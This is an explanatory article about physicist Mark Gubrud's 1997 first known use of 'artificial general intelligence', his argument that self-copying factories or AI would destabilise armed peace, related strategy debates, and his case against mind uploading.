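# Mark Gubrud: the 1997 use of "artificial general intelligence", the arms race warning behind it, and the case against autonomous weapons

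## Who is Mark Gubrud, and did he coin "artificial general intelligence"?

Mark Avrum Gubrud is an American-trained physicist who writes about arms control and emerging technology. In 1997 he wrote the earliest known text to contain the phrase "artificial general intelligence". The phrase, usually shortened to AGI, means AI able to do the range of intellectual work that humans do, and OpenAI and other companies now name it as their goal. Gubrud was writing about war, not trying to build AGI, and he wanted a term for machines that could take over the work people do in factories and armies. He coined the term if the earliest known use is enough, but a group of AI researchers came up with the same phrase independently around 2002, and it spread from them.

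In 1997 Gubrud was in the physics department of the University of Maryland and had taken up the ideas of K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology in the 1980s. Drexler proposed the assembler, a molecular machine that would build structures atom by atom and could also copy itself. Large-scale production by assemblers would be called molecular manufacturing. The factory system would need little beyond raw matter and energy, and would double in size each time the machines copied themselves. Gubrud thought one round of copying might take as little as fifteen minutes. He also wrote that nobody was close to building an assembler, and assemblers are still hypothetical.

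He prepared his paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), for a conference of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that Drexler had co-founded. (Gubrud's abstract describes a poster, but the paper's heading describes a talk.) The paper's thesis was that self-copying factories or fully automated arms production would make peace between equally strong powers unstable.

Gubrud did not finish his doctorate, in experimental physics, until 2010. By 2013 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, according to a biography from Arizona State University's law school (ASU College of Law, 2013). He had also joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that works for limits on robotic weapons. At Princeton he worked on robotic and space weapons, according to a second note from the law school.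 He taught physics at the University of North Carolina and later held an adjunct post in its Curriculum on Peace, War and Defense. He also wrote for *Futurisms*, a blog of the journal The New Atlantis, and had his own blog, *1.0 Human*, according to the journal. None of these posts was in AI research, which probably helps explain why the AI researchers who later took up the phrase had not noticed his use of it.

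### What he meant by it

Most of the 1997 paper is about assemblers. The term "artificial general intelligence" appears in the abstract and the opening overview without explanation. Gubrud doesn't take up AI as a subject until near the end, where he defines the term and argues that information technology could create the same military dangers even if assemblers never work.

Gubrud defines advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire, work with and reason from general knowledge. They must also be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

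The comparison of complexity and speed is mainly about hardware. Gubrud pointed out that electronic components already passed signals a million times faster than neurons. He also relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated that computers would equal brains, for the same money, within a few decades.

General knowledge lets a machine form a concept of a problem it has no special program for and reason through to an answer. Gubrud thought such a machine would have advantages over a person from the first day. It would not get tired or take breaks. Its makers could connect it directly to databases, fast calculators and even robotic test benches, and could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of education. He concluded that "merely to reproduce human intelligence" is probably to surpass it.

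Gubrud's main criterion is usability, meaning whether the machine can fill a job. His examples are organising and running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He could therefore drop requirements that a philosopher might have insisted on. The system may or may not be modelled on the brain, and it does not have to be conscious or have any ability that its job doesn't call for.

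Gubrud's paper explains the word "general" in its account of what had held back arms production. During the Cold War, he argued, people limited production more than materials or technology did. However much they hated the enemy, they got tired, made mistakes and went home to rest, and sometimes they resisted being sent to war. Computers had already replaced brains in many lines of work, but only one task at a time. They did not yet provide "a general replacement for the human brain". Once they did, he thought, the whole military and industrial system could run itself and obey orders without delay or resistance.

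Two oddities in Gubrud's wording matter for later arguments about who or what qualifies. First, he defines *advanced* artificial general intelligence. The adjective may be filler, or it may leave room for a lesser kind, a system that reasons generally but can't yet take over everyone's job. The paper doesn't settle which. Second, he measures AI against the human brain while predicting that real systems will resemble people only roughly and will skip past human equivalence by odd routes. A system could then be far better than any person at some work and useless at other work, which would count against it under the words "essentially any phase".

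Gubrud uses "artificial general intelligence" as a description and shows no sign of thinking he had named anything. He never shortens the phrase to initials, and he uses it interchangeably with "advanced artificial intelligence" and "human-equivalent AI".

### The same three words, five years later

Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to building machines with broad abilities at or above the human level. As Goertzel tells it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the working title was *Real AI*, which he knew would be too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but decided that the other suggestions were worse. Pei Wang, another researcher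 in the circle, had preferred the order "general artificial intelligence".

Another candidate was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil already used for much the same idea. Goertzel had two objections to it. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built, say, a very strong chess computer. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had a useful link to psychology, where IQ tests are supposed to measure the "g factor". Gubrud had shown no interest in IQ, and by "general" he meant that the machine could work anywhere in a factory or an army.

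The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss also claims a share of the credit from 2002. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which he co-wrote, credits Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly with coining the term for the book. I think Goertzel's version is more trustworthy on this point, if only because he credits someone else. He says he spread the term and "sort of" commissioned it, and he names Legg as its source.

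Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years after the book project began. His 2011 post says someone else pointed it out to him, but in another account he says Gubrud told him about it in person. The two men worked a short distance apart in Maryland and, according to the post, first met when Gubrud came to the second AGI conference "in 2010". The year is wrong, since *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2009) places the meeting in Arlington, Virginia, on 6–9 March 2009, and the 2010 conference was in Switzerland. AGI-09's *The Future of AI* doesn't list Gubrud among the speakers at the workshop on the last day, so he presumably attended as a member of the audience.

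No use of the phrase before 1997 is known, although Goertzel asked his readers in 2011 to send him earlier examples. Wang (2007) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online history last updated in February 2026, that the term "may have been used previously", but he names nobody. Dictionary.com dates the first record of *artificial general intelligence* to 2005–10, at least eight years after Gubrud used it. An older example could easily exist in an unscanned report, because the phrase is made of three ordinary words in a natural order.

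Gubrud's use of "artificial general intelligence" is the first known. Legg seems to have reinvented the phrase independently, although the evidence for that is mostly Goertzel's memory. Gubrud's paper was on the web, and the readers interested in nanotechnology and in thinking machines overlapped in those years. Somebody may therefore have seen the phrase there and forgotten the source, but there is no evidence that this happened.

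Goertzel and his colleagues popularised the term. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while Wang dates it to 2006. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, annual conferences began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. At first this was a small group outside mainstream AI, which mostly built systems for single tasks. Large companies adopted the label after the successes of deep learning, and Wang complains that many people now treat AGI and large language models as the same thing.

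### Gubrud's definition beside later ones

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Like Gubrud's definition, this one is based on the jobs a system can do, not on whether it has a mind. But "most" is much weaker than Gubrud's "essentially any". A system that beat people at two thirds of all paid work would meet OpenAI's standard, yet a factory using it could still depend on human engineers. That difference is decisive for Gubrud's purposes because he was worried about production with no human bottleneck. The charter also requires autonomy, which Gubrud's definition leaves out, and the machine he feared was an obedient one.

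In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold for artificial general intelligence. The scale rates systems on how well they perform compared with people and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Like Gubrud, the researchers did not require consciousness. But they concentrated on non-physical tasks, whereas Gubrud's first example was running a mine.

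Wang sorts the field by what people take the "G" to mean. Some mean a system that can solve every problem humans can solve, others one that can solve every computable problem, and others one that can at least try any problem that can be represented to it. Gubrud belongs to the first group. Wang reports the standard criticism of that view, that it is too centred on humans and outward behaviour, and traces many current quarrels about language models to it. The criticism has force against a theory of intelligence but less against Gubrud, because he was asking when armies and arms factories could do without people, and humans are the right measure for that question.

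### Has it arrived?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of an AGI era and said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. The society comes out of the research community that Goertzel and Wang helped to organise.

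That January, the writer Robin Sloan had argued, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. Sloan stresses the word "general". Earlier landmark systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, each had one purpose. Developers trained language models for a purpose too, but the models turned out to work for a vast range of others. On this view, that generality is the achievement the name always referred to.

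Others doubt that the question is worth much. Wang says that without an agreed definition, announcements that AGI is here are "only personal opinions", and he warns that claims that a system has some ability often rest on a single demonstration of it. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) goes further and argues, as its title suggests, that researchers should give up AGI as their guiding aim. It lists Gubrud's definition among many competing ones.

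Gubrud's definition is at least specific enough to test. Current systems easily meet the speed criterion. Complexity is harder to judge. The human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections between neurons, and the largest models with published sizes have parameters in the low trillions, but a parameter is not a synapse, so the comparison may mean very little. Since Gubrud did not require a machine to resemble a brain, it would be strange to reject one for insufficient complexity if it could do all the work.

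The case is strong for reasoning with general knowledge. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists what AI systems helped to produce in ten days of November 2026: a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, along with proofs in complexity theory and proposals in fundamental physics. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of the ability to *acquire* knowledge, because it tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal and rules without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The gap suggests that much of the shortfall came from losing that reasoning, and little from an inability to learn.

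The claim is weakest on usability. Even in mathematics, where AI has done best, VentureBeat found that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results, all of which are phases of the operation. The gap is wider outside the office, where people still run mines and factories and officers still plan battles, though with growing help from software. On a strict reading of "essentially any phase", AGI in Gubrud's sense had not arrived by late 2026, although a system that satisfies Sloan had.

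Those who think AI already meets Gubrud's definition can point to his word "usable". A machine can be usable in a job that law, habit or distrust reserves for people, so counting the jobs people still hold can't settle whether machines could do them. Trials could settle it if a system ran an entire mine or supply line for months with nobody stepping in.

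## Why did his 1997 paper expect new technology to make armed peace unstable?

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud starts from the possibility that fully automated factories could build more factories. If arms production could double in minutes or hours, a country that began its buildup slightly late might soon face a force many times the size of its own, so each side would have a reason to begin first. Once both had built up, their weapons would be so close together at sea and in space that a surprise attack there would give the attacker an advantage. Nuclear weapons, which had discouraged the superpowers from fighting, would deter war less reliably.

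The United States had no equal in 1997, but Pentagon planners had begun to write about "global peer competitors" that might appear between 2005 and 2025. They hoped to stay ahead through better technology. Gubrud thought they had learned the wrong lesson from the 1991 war with Iraq, an opponent whose equipment was a generation behind. In his view, America's industrial lead was a few years at most, and other countries stayed out of the arms race mainly because it cost too much. Self-copying factories would remove that obstacle, since most countries have enough raw material for an arsenal many times larger than any in history.

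Gubrud drew on two ideas from Cold War strategy, arms race stability and crisis stability, and expected the new technology to undermine both. Arms race stability means neither side gains much by building weapons faster than its rival, because the rival will catch up and a small gap doesn't matter. Crisis stability means neither side gains much by striking first or making another early move, such as mobilising.

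### Factories that copy themselves

Gubrud imagined weapons production in stages. Assemblers would copy themselves until they ran short of matter or energy, then build more specialised factories, which would make the weapons. Each stage might take minutes to hours, so in about a day a country could go from a small stock of assemblers to the largest arsenal its resources allowed, though he expected early systems to be slower.

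During the copying stage, he wrote, each lost generation means roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. If two countries have identical machines and start with the same number, the leader's advantage is:

ratio = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

With Gubrud's doubling time of fifteen minutes, a side that starts an hour late is four doublings behind, so the leader has 2⁴ = 16 times as many machines. If doubling took a month, an hour's lead would give the leader only about 0.1% more machines, too small an advantage to start a war over.

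| Doubling time | One hour late | One week late | One month late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | resources run out first | resources run out first |
| One week | 1.004 to 1 | 2 to 1 | about 20 to 1 |
| One month | 1.001 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| One year | 1.0001 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |

Resource limits eventually close the gap. Suppose each country has enough matter and energy for 24 doublings, and the leader starts at midnight and its rival at one o'clock. From one until six, the leader is ahead by 16 to 1. At six it reaches its limit while the rival keeps growing. The ratio falls to 8 to 1 at 6:15 and 4 to 1 at 6:30, and the two are level at seven.

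The leader therefore has a few hours to use its advantage. Gubrud thought even a few-to-one imbalance might guarantee a successful first strike. A weaker country might start building in secret to gain that advantage, then feel forced to attack before losing it. A stronger country that noticed the buildup might attack to stop it.

The formula is about the number of machines, though, and machines that are still copying themselves are not yet weapons. A leader that stops to build missiles grows more slowly. The latecomer may also have a large arsenal from before the race, including nuclear weapons, which a 16-to-1 lead in factories would not stop.

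### Forces mixed together at sea and in space

During the Cold War, each side could hide missile submarines in the ocean, which kept the standoff stable because a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make anything that large impossible to hide. He thought both sides would instead fill the sea and near-Earth orbit with small weapons. Nobody owns those places, so the two forces would be mixed together.

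If a given volume holds a thousand times as many weapons, the distance between neighbours falls to roughly a tenth, and a strike takes less time. But the victim's warning signals still have to cross the whole battlefield, at the speed of light or slower. A laser beam reaches a target three kilometres away in ten microseconds, while a warning from 3,000 kilometres away takes at least ten milliseconds, a thousand times as long. If the attacker has set all its weapons to fire at the same instant, it can destroy most of the victim's weapons before a warning can reach them and trigger automatic retaliation.

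The effect is weaker along land borders because missiles still have to fly to their targets. But Gubrud expected flight times to become very short there too.

A surprise attack at sea or in space gains little if the victim can still destroy the attacker's cities. Gubrud recognized this and acknowledged that a commander might hope to confine the fighting to the contested zones, but he thought it more likely that "a war would find a way to start itself". This is a judgement about how people act under pressure, and he doesn't prove it with his arithmetic.

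### Could nuclear weapons still keep the peace?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country being able to retaliate after an attack. Gubrud described several ways advanced nanotechnology could weaken the threat of retaliation. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps in days. Missile defence had always been close to hopeless because a single warhead that gets through does unacceptable damage, but self-copying factories could supply interceptors in almost any number. Insect-sized devices could secretly enter a country in peacetime and disable its missiles at a prearranged time. Governments usually tolerate spying, but a country that found such devices might not know whether they were only for spying or were part of an attack already under way.

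A threatened nuclear power could respond by building more bombs. The world had made about 125,000 since 1945, and Gubrud thought the United States could produce hundreds of thousands with ordinary technology. With nanotechnology, he could easily imagine millions. Radiation damages nanomachines, so states might also design bombs to poison whole regions. He suspected that even this new balance of terror would be unstable. He concluded that "deterrence will become obsolete". That claim is stronger than his analysis supports, since he had just described how states might prolong deterrence, though with terrible consequences.

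*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on nanotechnology. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up science, a rival could find a way to defeat such a system long before its replacement is ready.

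### The same danger from AI alone

Gubrud's argument holds even without assemblers, because AI could also remove the human fatigue and refusal that had limited earlier arms races. A fully automated production system could, by definition, copy itself, although he expected ordinary factories to do so much more slowly than assemblers.

Researchers are still studying how quickly robot production could grow. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, tentatively estimate that robots directed by abundant AI might at first double in number in about a year, and eventually in days or weeks. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates about a year, using US government data on what each industry buys from the others. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, which also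 finds that a shortage of precision gears would limit a rapid increase in humanoid robots.

With one doubling a year, a country that starts a month late is only about 6% behind, and its government has time to notice and respond. With one doubling a week, it is behind by about 20 to 1. AI alone could therefore produce Gubrud's arms race, but probably not in its early years.

He thought the worst case would be assemblers arriving with advanced AI or after it. AI would speed up the design of assemblers, which would then build far more powerful computers. If assemblers came first, the world might have time to get used to self-copying factories.

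This led him to the "technological singularity", which he took from the writer Vernor Vinge. Machines that can improve their own design might set off progress so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Others worried that such machines would escape human control, but Gubrud was more frightened of a superhuman technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself", with humanity caught in the crossfire. He compared approaching a singularity to falling towards a black hole, whose gravity pulls harder on the nearer end of an object and can tear it apart. Rapid progress would likewise widen small differences between countries and between classes, and could break up the political order before any singularity arrived. He therefore wanted states to settle their military rivalry beforehand.

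### Trade, wages and unclaimed territory

Gubrud expected molecular manufacturing to change what countries fight over. If each country could make what it needed from local materials, countries would trade less and have less of a common interest in keeping the peace. Wage labour and global markets would "evaporate", leaving city populations without work or much hope of advancement, and demagogues could exploit their fear. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* later made the same argument about trade.

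The new machines would also open up resources in the oceans, Antarctica and space, where ownership is unsettled. Gubrud thought competition for these resources was the most likely source of serious hostility between leading powers, even between friendly democracies. He did not rule out a golden age of plenty, but he wrote that nobody knew how to organise one.

The forecast about trade depends on assemblers that can work with common local elements. AI without assemblers could still do away with wages, but its factories would need to import metals and computer chips.

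### His remedies, and the work with Altmann

Gubrud wrote that arms control depends above all on the will to cooperate, and that states with that will could do a great deal. This was his answer to the objection that a ban on military nanotechnology would be impractical and impossible to verify. He thought the greatest danger came from the sheer mass of weapons, and that inspectors could check whether a country was producing them in bulk or preparing facilities to do so. Countries would let their treaty partners monitor sites on their territory.

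He also wanted a treaty banning weapons in orbit and the targeting of objects in space from the ground. He thought states should settle who owns the resources of the sea and space before anyone can exploit them. He also thought they should finish nuclear disarmament, despite his argument that nuclear weapons might slow an aggressor armed with nanotechnology. He considered it inexcusable to live with the risk of nuclear war when the major powers had no dispute worth fighting over. Eventually, he argued, states would need an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime", although each country would keep its own local laws.

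The inspection plan works best against slow, early systems that need large facilities. Gubrud expected mature assemblers to build their own facilities as they went, so a country could keep a small stock and leave little for inspectors to find until an arms race began. Politics was also an obstacle because, he wrote, only fear of war creates public demand for arms control, and that fear is weakest in quiet times, when agreement would be easiest.

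In *Military Nanotechnology*, the German physicist Jürgen Altmann (2006) summarises Gubrud's argument and calls the danger of starting late "early-advantage instability". Most of the book concerns military technology that states could plausibly build soon, such as metal-free firearms, small missiles, tiny sensors and implants in soldiers. Altmann judges each by its effects on arms control and the law of war, on stability, and on people and society, and he proposes limits on the worst before armies adopt them. Gubrud commented on parts of the text. In 2004 the two had also published joint work arguing that every side would be safer if states verifiably contained the more dangerous uses.

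The collaboration gave Gubrud's case for early limits a basis that did not depend on assemblers. Altmann also argued that, although no inspection can catch all cheating, inspections only have to make the risk from undetected cheating smaller than the risk of having no limits.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) treat whether molecular manufacturing is possible as an open question. They cite doubters including the chemist Richard Smalley, who objected that a molecular machine's "fingers" would be too thick to control every atom in a reaction and that the atoms would stick to them. Some evidence suggests it might be possible. Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by following instructions, and scanning tunnelling microscopes can move single atoms into place. But ribosomes make only proteins,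 and moving single atoms with a microscope is a long way from running a factory.

Similar doubts came up in August 1997 on the extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits. Carl Feynman pointed out that the simplest known self-reproducing organism needs about a million bits of genetic information, as much as goes into designing a car. In years of work, Drexler and a colleague had designed some bearings, a transmission and a few other parts. At that rate, Feynman wrote, a complete assembler would take about a thousand years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, replied that those designs were highly refined and that a crude replicator built from many identical parts would be much easier. Both agreed that superhuman AI could do the design work quickly.

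Even a working assembler might not copy itself in fifteen minutes. Some bacteria double almost that fast, but Davidson and Hadshar suspect that machines so simple could not build complex industrial goods. They think fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, are a better guide. With a two-day doubling time, a side that started an hour late would be less than 2% behind, but one that started a week late would still be behind by about 11 to 1.

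Umbrello and Baum also question whether assemblers would lead to an arms race. They argue that only about ten of some 200 countries have built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. They add that most states now want precise weapons with less destructive power, and that assemblers could make these cheap enough to replace nuclear ones. The point about demand is good, but the nuclear comparison is less convincing, because nuclear weapons are expensive and require scarce materials, and Gubrud's argument was about what happens when those barriers disappear.

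### One winner, or several rivals?

Gubrud expected several countries to reach molecular manufacturing at about the same time, because the research was international and an early lead would be very expensive. A country that got ahead would have at most a few years to impose its will, and it would still face nuclear arsenals. He also doubted that democratic leaders would attack a large country without provocation.

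Others on the extropians list thought the first country to succeed would rule the world. In the thread *Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) called it "very dubious" to assume otherwise. Mark Grant answered with imaginary posts that made the same prediction about nuclear weapons in 1937 and gunpowder in 1337. He argued that a balance of power soon forms whenever several groups can develop a technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, replied that nanotechnology, unlike gunpowder, could subdue an enemy within days.

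The next question was whether a lead would last. Damien Sullivan expected the trailing laboratories to pool their work, but Bostrom thought partners would rather join the leader. Feynman gave the example of the Soviet Union, which caught up quickly after 1945 because it knew from the American bomb what worked. Bostrom answered that with faster design cycles, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in technology.

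That reply is a problem for Gubrud because his own formula leads to the same conclusion. If machines double every fifteen minutes, countries that arrive "more or less" together, perhaps a month apart, are not military equals. His best defence is that early assemblers would be slow and that nuclear weapons would protect the countries that were behind until they caught up. Bostrom accepted that nuclear weapons would probably deter at the early stages. Judging from the thread, it is plausible that countries would arrive together if progress is gradual, but a single winner is plausible if the last steps are sudden.

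The two men largely agreed about what rivalry would be like if it emerged. Bostrom borrowed Drexler's image of two men pointing guns at each other's heads, with their power balanced but their situation unstable. In a 1999 post to the list, Yudkowsky called Gubrud's paper the "only halfway sane analysis" he had seen and predicted that threatened nuclear powers might strike first.

### A recent answer: sabotage as a deterrent

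In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ask much the same question about AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They fear that it could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. Some of the weapons they imagine resemble Gubrud's, including sensors that expose submarines and missile defences that prevent retaliation. They also expect states to act early, out of fear of a rival's breakthrough.

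But Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could keep the peace. They expect frightened states to sabotage the leader's project before it is finished, rather than hurry to build as Gubrud expected. A rival could start by spying, then corrupt the AI's training or hack a data centre's cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. If every government expects this, none should try for a monopoly. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend clear rules of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections. Gubrud also wanted inspections, but he considered covert sabotage one of the causes of war.

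Much of the disagreement is about how easy the target is to attack. A giant data centre takes years to build, and rivals can see it from space and hit it with a missile. A small stock of assemblers that doubles every fifteen minutes would give them no such opportunity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects also become hard to hack or sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. It also expects deterrence to slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to trample them.

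*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic and expresses Bostrom's old position in game theory. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike becomes less attractive as the damage from retaliation grows. In the paper's model of the AI race, there is no threat of retaliation, so waiting protects neither country. This result depends on the assumption that the first country to get AGI dominates the second in every field. Gubrud's 1997 objection still applies, because a country that has lost the race may still have its nuclear missiles, and the winner would have to be sure of stopping them.

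## Why does he think mind uploading would not preserve the person?

Gubrud thinks mind uploading, the proposed transfer of someone's mind from the brain to a computer, would copy the person and kill the original. He accepts that engineers might one day build a machine that behaved like a particular person, remembered that person's life and was conscious. But they would have to take the person's brain apart to build it, and he doesn't see how a copy helps someone who is dead.

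His opponents were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Many of them hoped to join the superhuman technology he had feared in 1997. A mind running on a computer could add memory and faster processors, keep backups, travel through space as a beam of light and control any robot body.

These hopes depend on a theory of what a person is. Moravec, whose computing forecasts Gubrud had used in 1997, held that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that the flesh is "mere jelly". The philosopher Eric Olson connects uploading with the widely held theory that a person continues to exist through psychological continuity. On this theory, you are the same person as yesterday because your mental properties resemble yesterday's and were caused by them. If a computer's mental properties resembled yours and came from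 yours in much the same way, the person in the computer would then be you.

### The argument of June 2010

Gubrud set out his case in *Why Transhumanism Won’t Work* (2010), a guest post for *Futurisms*. That weekend Patrick Hopkins, a philosophy professor at Millsaps College, was due to tell the H+ Summit, a transhumanist conference at Harvard, that uploading will not work. Hopkins was a transhumanist and had told Gubrud he would love to be uploaded. But he thought the hope of uploading relied on treating the mind as a soul, which contradicts materialism, the view that everything is physical.

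Gubrud's own argument can be put in six steps:

1. Information exists only in physical form. To "transfer" it, a device measures one object and makes matching changes in another.
2. An uploading machine would therefore measure a brain and make something to match, which is copying.
3. Anyone who claims that the person has moved must name something that left the brain and arrived in the computer. Moravec calls it a pattern or process, and Kurzweil calls it our "fundamental identity".
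4. That something does the job of a soul, because it can leave the body and takes the true person with it. Yet transhumanists usually deny believing in souls.
5. Any remotely plausible procedure would take the brain apart, which kills its owner.
6. Uploading therefore cannot work as an escape from death.

He extended this criticism to transhumanism, which he called "uploading writ large" because it assumes that humanity has an essence that could survive any change to human bodies and pass into machines.

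The argument was about ten years old by then. Gubrud (2000) had asked Yudkowsky, "What THING 'moves'?" in a March 2000 email, *Good exchange with Eliezer*. He took the argument to a transhumanist conference at Yale in 2003. The programme includes Gubrud's claim that nobody can describe moving a self to another body without invoking supernatural entities (Hughes, 2003, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*). In his conference paper, "Bursting the Balloon", he called the supposed move "identity transfer". "Identity fallacy" is a convenient label for the mistake he saw in arguments for such a transfer, but he doesn't use that phrase in the 2000 email or the 2010 essay.

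### Three ways to upload one person

Suppose a hospital scans a woman named Ruth without harming her and runs a simulation of her brain. Ruth then goes home. The simulation remembers her childhood and believes it is Ruth. If a car kills her on the way home, the simulation keeps running, but that seems little comfort to her.

In the 2000 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that if the copying errors were smaller than the brain's ordinary noise, the copy would have as much claim to be the original as the person who was copied. Gubrud replied that one was still the original and the other the copy. In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, Wiley (2023) also disputes the common view that only the woman who goes home continues Ruth's stream of consciousness.

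Gubrud's best reply is to imagine more copies. If the hospital makes a million and then scraps all but one at random, does Ruth automatically become the one that is left? If two copies were each strictly identical to Ruth, they would be identical to each other, but they are not, since one can be running while the other is switched off. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern can say that Ruth has branched and that both copies continue her. That may be reasonable, but it gives up the simple claim that Ruth moved into the machine.

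Now suppose the scanner destroys Ruth's brain as it works. The simulation is the same as before, but no living Ruth remains to dispute its claim to be her. Gubrud sees no reason why killing her should turn a copy into her. Some defenders of psychological continuity add a rule that a person survives as long as there is only one successor. But then Ruth's survival could depend on whether a technician in another building runs the file a second time. Gubrud had complained in 2003, with good reason, about "arbitrary rules" of this kind.

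Gradual replacement is a harder case for Gubrud. In Moravec's version, a robot surgeon simulates a few of Ruth's neurons at a time and replaces them with the simulation. Ruth stays awake and notices no change. Eventually her skull is empty, and Moravec concludes that her mind is in the machine.

Gubrud answers that people can die without noticing, since a nearby bomb could destroy a brain faster than its neurons could signal. So Ruth's failure to notice anything doesn't prove that she survived or that she died. The bomb case also differs from hers because it leaves nobody to continue the conversation.

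He also tells the story in two ways. In one, tiny robots upgrade each neuron and Ruth wakes every day feeling normal. In the other, they kill each neuron and replace it with a device, until they have killed her whole brain. He says both describe the same physical events. The comparison shows how much the wording influences people, but not which wording is right. In the comments on a later reply to his essay, he raised a harder case, in which the robots replace each neuron with two artificial ones working in parallel. The slow procedure might then produce two Ruths, which would bring back the copying problem.

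A commenter named Michael asked why the constant replacement of molecules in our cells doesn't kill us too. Gubrud replied that each of us is a single body and a single life, continuous from birth to death. The brain replaces very few neurons after early childhood. A living neuron stays alive while it renews its own molecules, whereas Moravec's surgeon permanently disables it. That difference is real, but it takes a further argument to show that it determines whether Ruth survives.

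It also leaves him without a clear line. People with cochlear implants are obviously still people, so some artificial parts are allowed. When another commenter asked where he would stop, Gubrud compared the question to placing a guard rail on a slippery path, which the park service has to put somewhere. Laws often have to work like that, but it is a less satisfying way to decide whether somebody has died.

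Many people who doubt that a copy would preserve the person still think gradual replacement would. Kurzweil now seems to agree with them. Mind Matters (2025) reports that in his 2024 book he thinks a copy probably isn't you, but that gradually replacing your neurons would preserve you. The article objects that both procedures preserve the pattern, so a person who survives only one of them must be more than a pattern. It concludes that the person must also have a soul, which Gubrud accused uploaders of tacitly assuming. But the extra ingredient could also be physical continuity, which requires nothing supernatural.

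Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does. They imagine a surgeon replacing every neuron at the same instant, and argue that this is equivalent both to scanning and copying and to slow replacement, so speed can't determine whether the person survives. Their argument doesn't settle whether the person does survive, and Gubrud could accept it and conclude that Ruth dies in every case.

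He doubted that anyone would get to try uploading. He thought an artificial neuron would gradually behave less and less like the natural one would have, and that it would be much easier to borrow a few principles from the brain than to emulate a particular person's brain. He predicted that AGI, "the destroyer", would arrive well before uploading, "the savior".

### Verdoux's reply

Two weeks after the 2010 essay, the philosopher Philippe Verdoux published a reply, *Why “Why Transhumanism Won’t Work” Won’t Work*, which now carries the name Phil Torres. Torres (2010) attacked both the essay and "Bursting the Balloon", and accused Gubrud of "sciolism", or pontificating about a subject he hadn't studied.

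Torres's first objection was that transhumanism doesn't depend on uploading. Hopkins, for example, rejected uploading and was still a transhumanist. Torres quoted the writer Kyle Munkittrick, who compared Gubrud's argument to saying we can't cure cancer because cold fusion is impossible. Stolyarov later made the same point in *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* (2013). Gubrud had partly anticipated the objection with his claim about an essence of humanity, which he repeated in response. But someone who wants a longer life or a better memory needn't believe in such an essence, so the objection succeeds, and Gubrud doesn't prove all that he claims in his essay's title.

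Torres also accused him of confusing the mind with personal identity. An upload might be conscious and be you, as Kurzweil believes, or be conscious without being you, or be neither. Gubrud replied that he was criticising Moravec and Kurzweil for that same confusion. This is a fair defence, because he had already told commenters that an upload would be conscious and that the original person would still be dead. The essay is much less clear about this.

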